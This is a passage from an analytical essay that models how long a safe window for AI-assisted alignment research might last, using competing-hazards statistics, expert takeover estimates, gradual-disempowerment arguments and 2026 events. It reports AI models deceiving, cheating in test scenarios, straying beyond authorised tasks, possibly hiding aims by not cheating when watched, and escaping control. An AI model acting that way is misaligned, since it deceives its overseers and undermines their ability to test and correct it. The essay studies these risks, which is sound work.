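Developers can lower m by withholding models that test badly. According to the Reuters report *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (September 2026), OpenAI dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, and the Wall Street Journal reported more deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November instead.

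The decision is encouraging, because a commercial company delayed a product for the right sort of reason. How much it lowers the hazard depends on the tests. If 10 percent of new models had dangerous aims and the tests caught half of those without rejecting any good ones, 5.3 percent of the models that passed would still be dangerous. Those would also tend to be the dangerous models best at recognising tests. Anthropic considers catastrophic harm from customers' use of its models unlikely compared with harm from its own internal use. If that is also true of OpenAI, keeping a model from customers leaves most of the danger in place unless the company also restricts the model internally.

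The security startup Gray Swan publishes test results for many models in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* (December 2026). Across 25 scenarios, GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 percent of runs, Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1 percent, Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0 percent, Grok 4.7 in 50.9 percent and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8 percent.

It would be a mistake to use any of these numbers as a hazard rate in the competing-hazards model, because cheating on a task usually does limited damage and the rates are per run in chosen scenarios, not per month. If every cheat were a catastrophe, even the best AI model would have a 55 percent chance of causing one within 100 runs. The ranking might also mislead, because a capable model with hidden aims would have good reason not to cheat where it might get caught.

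The rates do matter for the quality of AI-assisted research, because an agent that cheats on half of its tasks would make a poor alignment researcher even if it never endangered anyone.

### From expert estimates to monthly rates

No test gives a rate, so the remaining source is expert judgement, and experts disagree widely. The AI Futures Project's 75 percent for an 18-month takeoff, which Gan also uses, is at the high end. Paul Christiano, who helped pioneer the training of AI on human feedback, said in November 2026 that he sees "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", as Forbes Australia reported from the Hinton Lectures in Toronto. He gave no percentage there. Gan cites lower figures for comparison, 25 percent by 2100 from forecasters and 5 to 10 percent from surveyed researchers.

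To turn a probability P over T months into an average monthly hazard, take the cumulative hazard and divide it by the number of months:

average hazard = −ln(1 − P) / T

The table applies this to the AI Futures Project's figure, and to 25 and 5 percent over an assumed 36 months, Christiano's period. The last row uses the forecasters' own horizon.

| Chance of failure | Period | Cumulative hazard | Average hazard per month |
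|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 18 months | 1.386 | 7.7% |
| 25% | 36 months (assumed) | 0.288 | 0.80% |
| 5% | 36 months (assumed) | 0.051 | 0.14% |
| 25% | To 2100, about 73 years | 0.288 | 0.03% |

The highest of the first three rates is 54 times the lowest. If each rate were constant and there were no other risks, the median windows would be 9 months, 7 years and 40 years.

Much of this spread comes from differences in the questions. The same 25 percent probability gives a monthly rate 24 times as high if it covers three years as it does if it covers the rest of the century. Survey questions for researchers have usually concerned human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power, sometimes within a century and sometimes with no date, while the AI Futures Project's 75 percent assumes that a rapid takeoff is already under way. A person could consistently believe both numbers. None of the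 questions covers silent degradation of research, which could end the safe period without a takeover.

An average also doesn't show how the hazard changes over time. With the four-month doubling time in Example B, misalignment alone has a 12 percent chance of ending the safe period by month 18 and a 95 percent chance by month 36. Getting 25 percent by month 36 instead, with the same doubling time, would require a starting hazard about a tenth as high, or 0.01 percent a month.

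That tenfold change lengthens the median window from 27.7 to 40.9 months in a misalignment-only model, but only from 21.4 to 26.3 months when the model also includes misuse and structural disruption as in Example B.

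## Structural disruption: gradual loss of human influence and sudden loss of the conditions for research

In Example B, structural disruption starts at 0.4 percent a month and doubles every year. This hazard is harder to break into factors than the other two because it has no attackers or misbehaving models to count. It also covers two quite different dangers. People might slowly lose influence over the economies and governments they depend on, or a war, a crash or a political fight might suddenly take away what alignment researchers need.

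### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that humanity could permanently lose control of its future without any AI system seizing power. Its premise is that economies, states and cultures mostly give people what they want, partly because people vote, strike and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems can't run without human work. A government funded by taxes needs citizens who earn money, and even a dictator needs soldiers who will obey.

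If AI can do the work, the economy and government no longer depend on people. People then have less influence through voting, striking and shopping. A strike by replaceable workers, for example, achieves little. Companies and governments that keep humans in charge fall behind those that don't, so they are all under pressure to hand over decisions to AI. AI is also better than people at pursuing whatever a system already rewards, including things that harm them.

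The losses then reinforce one another. Companies that grow rich on AI can buy influence over policy and use it to grow richer. Attempts to repair one system can weaken another. For example, if the state supports everyone who has lost their job, people come to depend on a state that no longer relies on their taxes. Kulveit and colleagues don't think aligning individual AI systems would be enough to prevent any of this.

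They distinguish absolute disempowerment, in which people struggle to afford food and housing in a rich economy, from relative disempowerment, in which people may live well but no longer have much influence. Workers have received about 60 percent of American GDP for over a century, and that share could fall towards zero while redistribution kept everyone comfortable. Relative disempowerment would be enough to make the period unusable for alignment research, because laboratories could be rich and busy while no government or company was able to act on their findings.

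### Slow damage with and without a final blow

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, distinguishes decisive risk from accumulative risk. In the decisive case, one abrupt event, such as an AI takeover, causes the catastrophe. In the accumulative case, smaller disruptions weaken society until even a modest event can trigger a collapse from which it can't recover. Kasirzadeh illustrates this with an imagined 2040 in which automation has eliminated nearly 40 percent of the jobs that existed before 2025, fake content has ruined public debate, and criminals use household devices to attack power grids.

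Gradual disempowerment can happen without a triggering event. Sienicki and Sienicki make the same point about accumulated dependence on AI, and add that delegation alone isn't disempowerment as long as people can realistically take back their authority.

Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, describes a model in which AI causes several distinct harms that interact to do much more damage together than they would separately, possibly amounting to an existential catastrophe. They interact mainly because some harms leave society less able to deal with others. Inequality can cause unrest, for instance, and a run of cyberattacks can use up the money and attention that another problem needs, much as Covid used up the spare capacity of British hospitals. Bales claims only that this is plausible enough to deserve study.

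### Whether people would let it happen

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the paper by Kulveit and colleagues, argues that even if wages disappeared, humans would still own the companies. AI could invest on their behalf, and governments could tax whatever AI systems earned. If alignment had been solved, the few dozen people who run the leading states and AI companies could ask truthful AI advisers where competition was taking them, and they would have every reason to stop before losing power themselves. The notes' rough guess is therefore that universal disempowerment despite solved alignment is a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misalignment.

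Defenders reply that ownership has value only while a state enforces it, and that formal power can outlast real power. For example, Britain's tax authority still collects revenue in the king's name, although the king has almost no say in how the government spends it. Critics answer that British kings did not drift into that position, since Parliament fought a civil war against Charles I and executed him.

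Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that the scenarios of Kasirzadeh and of Kulveit and colleagues contain only feedback that makes things worse, but people notice changes, object to them and organise. Jedlička thinks this could cause major social conflict, possibly before very advanced AI exists, because people react to what they think is coming. If so, a gradual loss of human influence becomes less likely and a sudden loss of the conditions for research becomes more likely.

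The most important objection for the window is that a slow process gives people time to respond. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* adds that AI systems could use that time to solve alignment. *the risk of gradual disempowerment from ai* calls gradual disempowerment a "Phase 2" problem, which people face only if they have already dealt with alignment and catastrophic misuse. On that view, it mostly comes after alignment research no longer needs the window. But the same essay warns that "gradual" may mean only a few years.

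### Erosion is not an event

Erosion has no date, so it has no hazard rate. There are two ways to fit it into the model anyway.

One approach is to pick a quantity that slowly gets worse and say the window closes when it crosses a limit. Statisticians call this a first-hitting-time model. Lee and Whitmore (2006), in *Threshold Regression for Survival Analysis*, mention its use for industrial strikes, where the gap between the two sides moves up and down until it reaches zero and the strike ends. The method can handle competing risks by giving each cause its own limit, and it allows for quantities that never reach a limit.

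Kulveit and colleagues suggest measures that could serve as the quantity, such as AI's share of GDP or the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI makes. The limit is harder to specify. Kasirzadeh leaves estimating the critical thresholds to other work, and *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) still lists finding them as a research priority. Engineers have the same problem with wear in machines. In *On competing risk and degradation processes*, Singpurwalla (2006) notes that the usual models assume an item fails when visible damage reaches a threshold "whose nature is not specified".

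The other way is to leave the window open but count only the share of each month's research that people can still trust and act on.

The two methods can give quite different answers. Suppose the useful share falls by 2.5 percentage points a month (another invented input), from 100 percent at the start to zero in month 40. The misalignment and misuse hazards are those of Example B, research output doubles every six months, and the erosion replaces the structural hazard. The limit for the first method is 50 percent, which the useful share reaches in month 20.

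| Treatment of the erosion | Median window, months | Mean window, months | Research-weighted window, months of work at the starting pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore it | 23.8 | 22.1 | 168 |
| Close the window at 50 percent | 20.0 | 17.0 | 62 |
| Keep the window open and reduce output | 23.8 | 22.1 | 76 |

The second method leaves the length of the window unchanged but counts 55 percent of the research as lost. The first method counts research at full value until month 20 and at zero after that, so its result is very sensitive to the limit. The research-weighted window is 23 months of work with a limit of 70 percent, which the useful share reaches in month 12, and 123 months with a limit of 30 percent.

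Both methods give the same figure for the research, 76, in the special case where every limit between 0 and 100 percent is equally likely, because the chance that the window hasn't yet hit its limit then equals the useful share. The mean length of the window still differs, at 14.9 months by the first method and 22.1 by the second.

The loss also depends on how fast the useful share erodes. If the share took ten years to reach zero, reduced output would lower the research total by 18 percent. A limit of 50 percent would lower it by practically nothing, because misuse or misalignment would almost certainly have ended the safe period before the share fell that far, at month 60.

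Reduced output seems the better method for gradual disempowerment, since it doesn't require a limit that nobody can locate. Kasirzadeh's accumulative risk, however, ends in an event. Singpurwalla describes a suitable model, in which sudden failure becomes more likely as damage builds up. If the hazard of collapse were 4 percent a month multiplied by the share already lost, the erosion in the example would give an 18 percent chance of collapse within 20 months.

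### Losing the conditions for research overnight

Sudden disruptions such as wars, government seizures and financial crashes happen at identifiable times, so a hazard rate suits them. A war could cut off the supply of chips. If a government took over a laboratory and made its work secret, outside researchers would lose access to the strongest models. A financial collapse could bankrupt a developer, and its creditors might sell its computing power to the highest bidder. After a severe enough political rupture, a government might refuse to believe any company's safety findings.

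Any of these would end the window only if the loss was broad and lasting. A war unrelated to AI could also cause such a loss. It wouldn't count as structural disruption, but a complete model would need a background hazard for it.

Three events in 2026 give some idea of what smaller shocks do.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Anthropic's terms forbade the Pentagon to use Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In February Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth demanded a contract that allowed all lawful uses, and Anthropic refused. On 3 March Hegseth formally declared Claude a supply-chain risk, and three days later the Pentagon ordered it removed within 180 days, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Challenge to Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026), which draws on the court's opinion.

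In August a federal judge in California found a parallel designation to be "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). But on 25 September an appeals court in Washington, ruling under a different law, sided with the Pentagon by two votes to one. The ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude from its systems and bar its use in defence work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

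This barely changed the window. Anthropic kept its models and computing power and continued to publish alignment research. Its 2025 Pentagon contract was worth $200 million, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). That is very little for a company seeking a stock-market valuation of at least $1.3 trillion.

The court's reasoning is more worrying than the loss of business. The majority held that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it from doing national-security work. Alignment research largely aims to give developers the ability to decide what a model will and won't do. A government that sees this ability as a threat in private hands has a reason to want control of it. The ruling may therefore have made a later seizure slightly more likely, but there is no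 way to quantify the increase.

### The votes against data centres

In the American elections of 3 November, voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures, according to *The Coming Data Center Slowdown Might be Good for AI Developers* (MacCarthy and Klaus, 2026). Dan Ives, a usually optimistic technology analyst, then estimated that companies would abandon at least 10 percent of the 800 to 1,000 AI data centres planned in the United States, and that up to 20 percent could face a much longer approval process (Oreskovic, 2026, *Tech stocks are suffering their biggest selloff since Covid*). Analysts at UBS thought construction pauses could put about 30 percent of the capacity expected in 2028 at risk (Reuters, 2026, *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day*).

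These estimates are about data centres that companies have yet to build. Losing some of them would not reduce current research, but it could slow the growth of AI. Suppose American capacity would have doubled in 2028 but loses 30 percent of the additions. It then grows by a factor of 1.7, which means doubling every 15.7 months instead of every 12. If all three hazards in Example B slowed in the same proportion from the start, the median window would lengthen from 21.4 to 24.6 months.

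But the amount of research would hardly change, because AI's research output would also double more slowly, every 7.8 months instead of every six. The research-weighted window would be 137 months of work instead of 138. The extra three months would mainly help research that depends on human time.

The real effect could be smaller. Oreskovic quotes Meta's president, Dina Powell McCormick, as saying that every large data-centre operator is now considering building abroad. MacCarthy and Klaus expect scarcer computing power to make companies spend less on training new models. That would help delay the end of the window, but a company short of computing power might also cut safety research because it brings in no revenue. On balance, the votes probably delayed the end of the window a little.

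They are also some evidence against the idea that people have already lost much of their influence. Voters disrupted the plans of companies that spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year, and Jedlička finds this kind of resistance missing from the gradual scenarios.

### The fall in technology stocks

Technology shares fell sharply two days after the elections. Oreskovic reports that the Nasdaq was down 5.2 percent at midday, a loss of more than $3 trillion, and Reuters reports that an index of chip companies fell by as much as 11.2 percent. The broader S&P 500 lost 4.4 percent (Stanciuc, *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months*, 2026). By 20 November the Nasdaq had fallen 12.5 percent in a month and was down for the year (The Bull, *Nasdaq Composite Moves Red On Year, As Tech Sells Down*, 2026).

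Many investors blamed the elections. MacCarthy and Klaus disagree, because AI stocks were already falling in October. That month the research firm Gartner estimated that the industry would spend $7 trillion on infrastructure through 2030 and earn only $3.6 trillion from it.

Data centres keep running when share prices fall. Even after the fall, Ives expected the largest technology companies to invest more than $1 trillion in 2027, though he now thought growth in their spending would peak that year instead of in 2028 or 2029. If he is right, the fall had little effect on current research and may have slightly delayed more dangerous models.

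Debt could disrupt researchers' access to computing power. CoreWeave, which rents out computing power, is one of several companies that borrowed heavily to build data centres, and Reuters reports that the cost of insuring its debt against default reached a record. If several such companies failed together, new owners would probably keep the machines running, but researchers might lose access for months. By mid-November, CoreWeave's shares had partly recovered and no such group of failures had occurred.

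### Whether it belongs in the model

The case for including structural disruption as a third hazard is that leaving it out amounts to setting its rate to zero. A rate of zero is hard to defend, because better safeguards and better alignment training would do little to prevent a war or a financial collapse.

However, none of the three events in 2026 came close to ending the safe period, and the votes may have extended it. A hazard rate can only shorten the period, so it misrepresents shocks that slow AI down. Some events could also be counted twice, since a war over a stolen model could count as both structural disruption and misuse. Gradual loss of human influence may come too late to matter, if it is a problem that arises after alignment has been solved.

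Splitting the category is probably the best solution. Sudden losses would enter the model as a third hazard, while shocks that only slow AI would lengthen the doubling times of all the hazards and of research output. Gradual disempowerment would lower the useful share of research output below 100 percent, unless somebody finds a limit at which the research stops. The 0.4 percent a month in Example B would then cover only sudden losses, and the events of 2026 are too few and too mild to replace it with an estimate.

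## When the risks share causes or change one another

A war over a stolen model would start as misuse and end as structural disruption. Even when risks are linked in this way, the total hazard rate is still the sum of the cause-specific rates, because each rate already includes any effect that the other risks have on it.

Survival probabilities that come from separate studies can't always be multiplied as they were in Example B. Suppose three groups of researchers each study one risk: misuse, misalignment or structural disruption. Each group estimates a 70 percent chance that the window would stay open for two years if its risk were the only one. If the risks are independent, meaning that learning whether any of them would have closed the window doesn't change the probabilities for the rest, the chance that the window stays open for two years is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34 percent. If they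 aren't independent, the true figure could be anywhere from 10 to 70 percent.

### From 10 to 70 percent

Suppose each of the three risks, acting alone, would close the window within the two years in 30 of 100 possible worlds. If the three groups of 30 worlds don't overlap, the window closes in 90 worlds and stays open in 10. If all three groups are the same 30 worlds, it stays open in 70.

| Chance of an open window with each risk alone | All three risks, failures never overlap | All three risks, independent | All three risks, failures always overlap |
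|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 85% | 86% | 95% |
| 90% | 70% | 73% | 90% |
| 70% | 10% | 34% | 70% |
| 50% | 0% | 13% | 50% |

Dependence matters less when the risks are small, so assuming independence causes little error in the first few months but can cause much more in later years. If the three survival probabilities for month 24 of Example B had come from separate single-risk studies, the chance that the window is still open could be anywhere from 21 to 70 percent, compared with 40 percent if the risks are independent.

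The wording of a forecasting question also matters. A 30 percent forecast for misuse could be the chance that misuse would close the window if it were the only danger, or the chance that misuse will be the first danger to close it. Only one danger can close the window first, so 30 percent forecasts of the second kind for three different dangers add up to 90 percent. That leaves exactly a 10 percent chance that the window stays open, whether or not the dangers are independent. Surveys about a single danger rarely make clear which kind of forecast they are collecting.

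### Why records of failures would not settle it

Tsiatis (1975) proved in *A Nonidentifiability Aspect of the Problem of Competing Risks* that even if we had perfect records of when and why many windows closed, we couldn't tell from them how the causes depend on one another.

The proof concerns animals exposed to several causes of death. For each cause, an animal has a potential survival time, the age at which it would die if nothing else could kill it. An observer sees only the shortest of these times and its cause. However closely the causes are linked, the observer can calculate from these records what share of living animals die of each cause at each age. A second population in which unrelated causes killed at exactly those rates would produce records that look identical. A model with independent risks can therefore fit any such data perfectly, and Tsiatis warns that a good fit is no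 evidence of independence.

Wrongly assuming that causes are independent can produce a large error. In one version of Tsiatis's example, which has two linked causes of death, 37 percent of the animals would be alive at age 10 (in arbitrary units) if only the first cause acted. An analyst who assumed independence would calculate 14 percent, even with perfect records.

Without further assumptions, the records only set limits on how many machines would survive if one cause were removed. Suppose that out of 100 machines, cause A has stopped 30, cause B has stopped another 30, and 40 are still running. If cause B had never existed, between 40 and 70 machines would still be running, because the 30 that B stopped could all have failed from A by now or all have survived it. Peterson published bounds of this type in 1976. Shih, Lo and Wilke call them "wide and uninformative" in *Nonparametric regression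 with dependent censoring or competing risks* (2026). Schwarz, Jongbloed and Van Keilegom, in *On the identifiability of copulas in bivariate competing risks models* (2012), cite Crowder's result that even someone who had the records and knew exactly how each cause would act alone could not work out the link between them.

Statisticians can get narrower answers by assuming more:

- *Differences between cases.* *The identifiability of the competing risks model* (1989) gives conditions under which measured differences between cases, such as patients' ages, are enough to overturn the negative result. The differences have to change the hazards or the survival times in certain regular ways.
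- *A known link.* Lo and Wilke (2022), in *A single risk approach to the semiparametric copula competing risks model*, describe methods that fix the link in advance, in the form of a copula (a function that combines separate survival probabilities into a joint one). They warn that assuming the wrong strength of link can badly bias the answer. Their own method estimates the strength, but needs a model for one of the risks and a family of copulas.
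- *A factor that affects only one risk.* If two measured factors both affect one risk and not the other, Shih and colleagues can compare the sizes of their effects without knowing the link. They can't recover the link itself.

Such assumptions are usually impossible to test. Akhmedov (2026), in *Refutable Exclusion Restrictions in Competing Risks with Categorical Covariates*, found an exception for two risks when each is affected by a factor that doesn't affect the other. Data can then show that at least one of the assumptions is wrong, but not which one.

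These methods probably wouldn't work for the usable window. A factor that changed misuse without affecting misalignment would be hard to find. Publishing a model's weights, for example, gives criminals more access but might also push competitors to hurry. More importantly, the methods need many comparable cases, most of them with an observed failure, but there is only one world, and no failure has ended its window yet. Any estimate of how the risks depend on one another therefore has to come from arguments about their causes. Tsiatis recommended something similar for diseases, where a realistic model would require closer analysis of the biology.

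### Racing as a shared cause

Statistical Horizons' *For causal analysis of competing risks* uses heart disease and cancer as an example of linked risks. If the two diseases share risk factors, a person's death from one is evidence about their risk of the other.

For AI, the most obvious shared risk factor is a race between countries or companies. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, list five catastrophic risks: takeover by misaligned AI, misuse of aligned AI, a preventive war, an accumulation of smaller disruptions, and a gradual transfer of power to AI. They call the five independent in the sense that they rest on different assumptions, so rejecting one gives little reason to reject the others. They also argue that racing makes catastrophe more likely in general. If they are right, and nobody knows how hard the leading countries will race, the five risks are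 not statistically independent.

Racing could raise all three hazards in the window model. A developer that moves twice as fast has half as long to use each generation of AI for safety research before the next one replaces it. Keeping dangerous systems away from criminals and terrorists depends partly on laws, which take time to write however fast developers move. Racing also increases military tension. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum worry, for instance, that AI could make nuclear submarines much easier to locate, leading nuclear powers to fear a first strike and react to more ambiguous signs of one.

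The risks can also affect each other directly. Grey and Segerie point out that someone misusing AI could corrupt a model's training and so make it misaligned. Sienicki and Sienicki note that an organisation's failures can give more people access to a dangerous system, and that institutions that rely on the same models may fail together.

### A careful world and a careless one

A made-up example illustrates the effect of a shared cause. Suppose the world is equally likely to be careful or careless, and nobody knows which. Misuse, misalignment and structural disruption each have a hazard of 0.2 percent a month in a careful world and 1.8 percent a month in a careless one, so each hazard averages 1 percent a month.

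In the careful world, the total hazard is 0.6 percent a month, and the window has an 87 percent chance of still being open after 24 months. In the careless world, the hazard is 5.4 percent a month and the chance is 27 percent. The two chances average 57 percent.

Someone who studied each risk separately would get a lower figure. Each risk alone has a 95 percent chance of leaving the window open in the careful world and a 65 percent chance in the careless one, or 80 percent on average. Multiplying the averages for the three risks gives 51 percent. This is too low because the failures cluster in the careless world, where two or three risks would often have closed the same window, and a window can close only once.

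| Months | Correct chance of an open window | Three separate survival chances multiplied | Three fixed hazards of 1 percent a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 73% | 71% | 70% |
| 24 | 57% | 51% | 49% |
| 36 | 47% | 38% | 34% |
| 60 | 37% | 23% | 17% |

The median window is 32 months, compared with 25 if the risks' separate survival chances are multiplied. So a shared cause makes the window more likely to be open than if the risks were independent, at least if each risk's own survival chance stays the same. This doesn't make any particular world safer. The world has a 50% chance of being careless, and in that case the median window is only 13 months.

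### When less of one risk means more of another

In some cases, reducing one risk increases another. *Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) discusses such a trade-off for AI that is better than humans at virtually all intellectual work. If such an AI is misaligned, it may try to take power for itself. If it does what its users want, a malicious user can direct it to take power for them. Success at alignment makes this type of misuse easier, because a dictator can't rely on an AI that ignores orders.

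They don't think the trade-off is inevitable, because some approaches to alignment would in principle not increase misuse, but they argue that many current techniques plausibly do. Reducing both risks would also take other measures, such as making models robust, limiting what AI systems can do, and above all good governance.

The two risks may also rise together, because teaching a model to refuse dangerous requests is part of getting it to behave as its developers intend, and a developer that does this badly may do the rest of its alignment work badly too. The trade-off seems more convincing for a plot that requires years of reliable service than for a single cyberattack.

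When one risk falls as the other rises, assuming they are independent makes the window look safer than it is. A modified version of the earlier example shows this. It includes only misuse and misalignment, each with an average hazard of 1 percent a month. In one world alignment goes well, which multiplies the misalignment hazard by 0.2 and the misuse hazard by 1.8. In the other it goes badly, and the multipliers are reversed. The total hazard is 2 percent a month in both worlds, so the window has a 62 percent chance of still being open after 24 months. Multiplying the separate survival chances, as if the risks were independent, gives 64 percent, which is slightly too high.

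### What quiet months reveal

With a shared cause, time without a failure is evidence about which world this is. A window is more likely to last 12 months in the careful world (93 percent) than in the careless one (52 percent). If it does last that long, the chance of being in the careless world falls from 50 to 36 percent:

0.52 / (0.52 + 0.93) = 0.36

The best estimate of the total hazard therefore falls from 3.0 to 2.3 percent a month, and after 24 quiet months it is 1.8 percent. Neither world has become any safer. The observer has only become more confident of living in the safer one. (The rule that hazards add still holds. Each cause-specific hazard, averaged over the worlds that remain possible, falls from 1.0 to 0.78 percent in the first year, and adding up the falling rates over 24 months gives the correct 57 percent.)

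Evidence about one risk is also evidence about the others. An observer who knew only that misuse had not closed the window in the first year would still lower the chance of a careless world to 45 percent, and would lower the estimates for misalignment and structural disruption too. If the risks were independent, a year without a misuse disaster would be no evidence about misalignment.

This reassurance depends on the starting odds, though. Somebody who began 80 percent sure that the world was careless would still be 69 percent sure after a quiet year. Growth in the hazards can also outweigh the reassurance. If the hazards in both worlds double every six months, the estimated total after a quiet year is 6.7 percent a month, which is much less than the 12 percent that growth alone would produce but more than twice the original 3 percent.

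Accidents that don't close the window can quickly undo the reassurance from the quiet year. Suppose such accidents are rare in both worlds but, like the failures themselves, nine times as frequent in the careless one. One accident at the end of that year would then raise the chance of a careless world from 36 to 83 percent.

### A window that survives a shock

A serious accident may do more than reveal which world this is. It may change the hazards themselves, because people react to it. Lindqvist (2022), in *Phase-type models for competing risks, with emphasis on identifiability issues*, represents competing risks as a diagram of states. Something moves between temporary states until it reaches one of several final states, one for each cause of failure. A simple version for the window has two temporary states:

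```
                      shock
 Window open, calm  ---------->  Window open, shaken
         |                               |
         v                               v
 Window closed: misuse, misalignment or structural disruption
```

A shock here is an event serious enough to change what governments and companies do, such as a pandemic, a limited war or an AI system that escapes and is caught. Within each state, the three hazards add up as usual. Lindqvist shows that different diagrams can produce exactly the same pattern of failures, so although the diagram makes an argument precise, a record of failures might not show whether the diagram is right.

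Let h be the total hazard in the calm state and s the monthly rate of shocks. A shock has a chance c of closing the window immediately. If the window survives, the shock multiplies the later hazard by r, which is below 1 if people become more careful and above 1 if the world becomes more dangerous. With constant rates,

mean window = 1/(h + s) + [s/(h + s)] · (1 − c)/(r · h)

The first term is the average time in the calm state. The second is the chance that a shock comes before any other failure, multiplied by the chance of surviving it and the average time left afterwards. Without shocks the mean window would be 1/h, so the possibility of a shock lengthens the window if

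r < 1 − c

In other words, the reaction to the shock has to cut the later hazard by a larger proportion than the chance that the shock itself closes the window. If that chance is 10 percent, the reaction has to cut the later hazard by more than 10 percent.

With a hazard of 3 percent a month and no shocks, the mean window is 33 months. Adding shocks at 2 percent a month, each with a 10 percent chance of closing the window, raises the mean to 44 months if surviving a shock halves the later hazard, but lowers it to 26 if surviving one doubles that hazard.

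The condition is stricter when caution fades. If the hazard halves for only a year after the shock and then returns to 3 percent, the shock lengthens the window only if it has less than a 14 percent chance of closing it, compared with 50 percent if the caution is permanent. Growing hazards also reduce the benefit. If they double every six months, halving them adds at most six months. The shock would then lengthen a window with 15 months left on average only if it had less than a 29 percent chance of closing it.

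The length of the window depends on the total hazard, and a shock may move the three hazards in different directions. Suppose each is 1 percent a month, and a cyberattack leads to laws that halve the misuse and misalignment hazards but also to a confrontation that raises the structural disruption hazard to 2.5 percent. The total rises from 3.0 to 3.5 percent, so the window gets shorter even though two of the three hazards have fallen.

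### Why a shock might increase the danger

One crisis can lead to others. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) gives the example of an AI race that increases tension between countries, after which an authoritarian government uses AI to attack another country's autonomous weapons. The race, the conflict and the misuse would happen at the same time, and people trying to manage one would have less time for the others.

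A disaster could also convince governments that AI is powerful without convincing them to slow down. *Warning shots for AI existential risk*, an essay that favours an immediate halt to the development of more capable general AI, finds problems with all of the several kinds of disaster it examines that might lead to restraint. People would have to notice the disaster, be surprised by it, blame AI for it and turn against AI development in response. It would also have to happen early enough to matter, with a suitable policy ready for governments to adopt.

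A pandemic would be sudden and terrible, but it might be impossible to prove that AI helped cause it. Scientists still disagree about the origin of Covid. Covid caused between 15 and 35 million excess deaths, yet it led to surprisingly little preparation for the next pandemic. Doctors would probably use AI to fight a new pandemic, which would be an argument for developing AI further. According to the essay, a severe outbreak could also keep governments busy while AI progress continued at nearly the same speed. In the model, r would then be above 1.

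Cyberattacks have a similar problem. When Anthropic reported that its model had carried out most of a spying operation, the company argued that the same abilities were crucial for defence. If an attack came during a confrontation between major powers, people might blame the enemy. Military successes with AI would encourage armies to buy more of it.

### Why a shock might make the world safer

The main argument on the other side is that governments are much better at reacting than at planning ahead. *Preparing for a warning shot* argues that regulating an abstract and unlikely danger in advance is politically hard to justify. After an accident, supporters of regulation can ask for a response to something that has already gone wrong, which a much wider range of people can understand and support.

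Engineers can learn from accidents as well. If Anyone Builds It's *Will there be warning shots?* describes the Apollo 1 fire, which killed the whole crew. NASA's engineers found out exactly what had gone wrong, and six of the seven Apollo spacecraft it later sent to land on the Moon succeeded. Detailed investigations of every crash have also helped keep fatal accidents in American aviation below one per 20 million flight hours. The page contrasts AI with these cases, because NASA was already close to having a working rocket, whereas researchers often can't explain why an AI model did something unexpected.

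*The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* argues that a disaster doesn't work as a warning unless people already understand the world in a way that gives the disaster meaning. By this argument, explaining the risks beforehand lowers r, even if it does nothing to prevent the disaster.

Governments may become cautious about AI without a disaster. *Warning shots*, a post by a writer who has followed the debate for more than 15 years, compares AI to nuclear weapons, whose destructive potential governments seem to have recognised before anyone had detonated one. The post argues that politicians could wait for a disaster in most other areas because their own lives weren't at risk, but an AI catastrophe could kill them too. It adds that concern has grown very fast since the start of 2026, and that job losses, open letters and less harmful incidents could be enough to make governments act. A commenter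 disagreed, arguing that most people's beliefs about such things are emotional, but thought that a vivid fictional scenario might work as well as a real event.

### Which shocks would lengthen the window

The arguments for greater danger seem stronger for the largest shocks. A pandemic or a war has a substantial chance of ending the safe period by itself, and it also weakens the governments that would have to regulate AI afterwards. An attack during an international crisis is especially unlikely to lead to restraint, because each side would want better AI for its own defence.

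A better candidate is an incident that does little damage and that people cannot plausibly blame on anything but AI, such as a model escaping from a company's control and being caught. It would have a small c and, if legislators already had a proposal to vote on, would make a reduction in r more likely. The American votes against data centres suggest that public opposition can restrict AI companies without any disaster. In that case c is zero, and any lasting reduction in the total hazard lengthens the window.

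A longer window still might not contain more alignment research. If the reaction to a shock also reduces the research done each month to a fraction u of what it was, the total amount of research increases only if

r < u · (1 − c)

Suppose, as before, that shocks come at 2 percent a month, and that each has a 10 percent chance of closing the window and otherwise halves the later hazard. If the new rules also halve the pace of research by stopping laboratories from using their best models for it, the average window still lengthens from 33 to 44 months. But it contains only 32 months' worth of research at the original pace, slightly less than the 33 months without shocks.

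## What a pause, or the removal of one risk, buys

In Example B, misalignment closes more than half of all windows. But removing it completely, with the other two hazards unchanged, would lengthen the median window only from 21.4 to 27.6 months. Removing either of the other hazards instead would lengthen it even less.

| Hazard removed | Median window, months | Mean window, months | Research-weighted window, if output doubles every 6 months |
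|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.4 | 20.2 | 138 |
| Structural disruption | 23.8 | 22.1 | 168 |
| Misuse | 25.4 | 23.9 | 190 |
| Misalignment | 27.6 | 28.1 | 1,135 |

The last column differs because without misalignment some windows last four or five years, and by then AI does hundreds of times as much research a month. Three quarters of the 1,135 months' worth of work comes after month 36, so the figure depends on output continuing to double for years. The extra research would also be less useful, because a world without a misalignment hazard would need much less alignment research.

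### The Taeuber paradox

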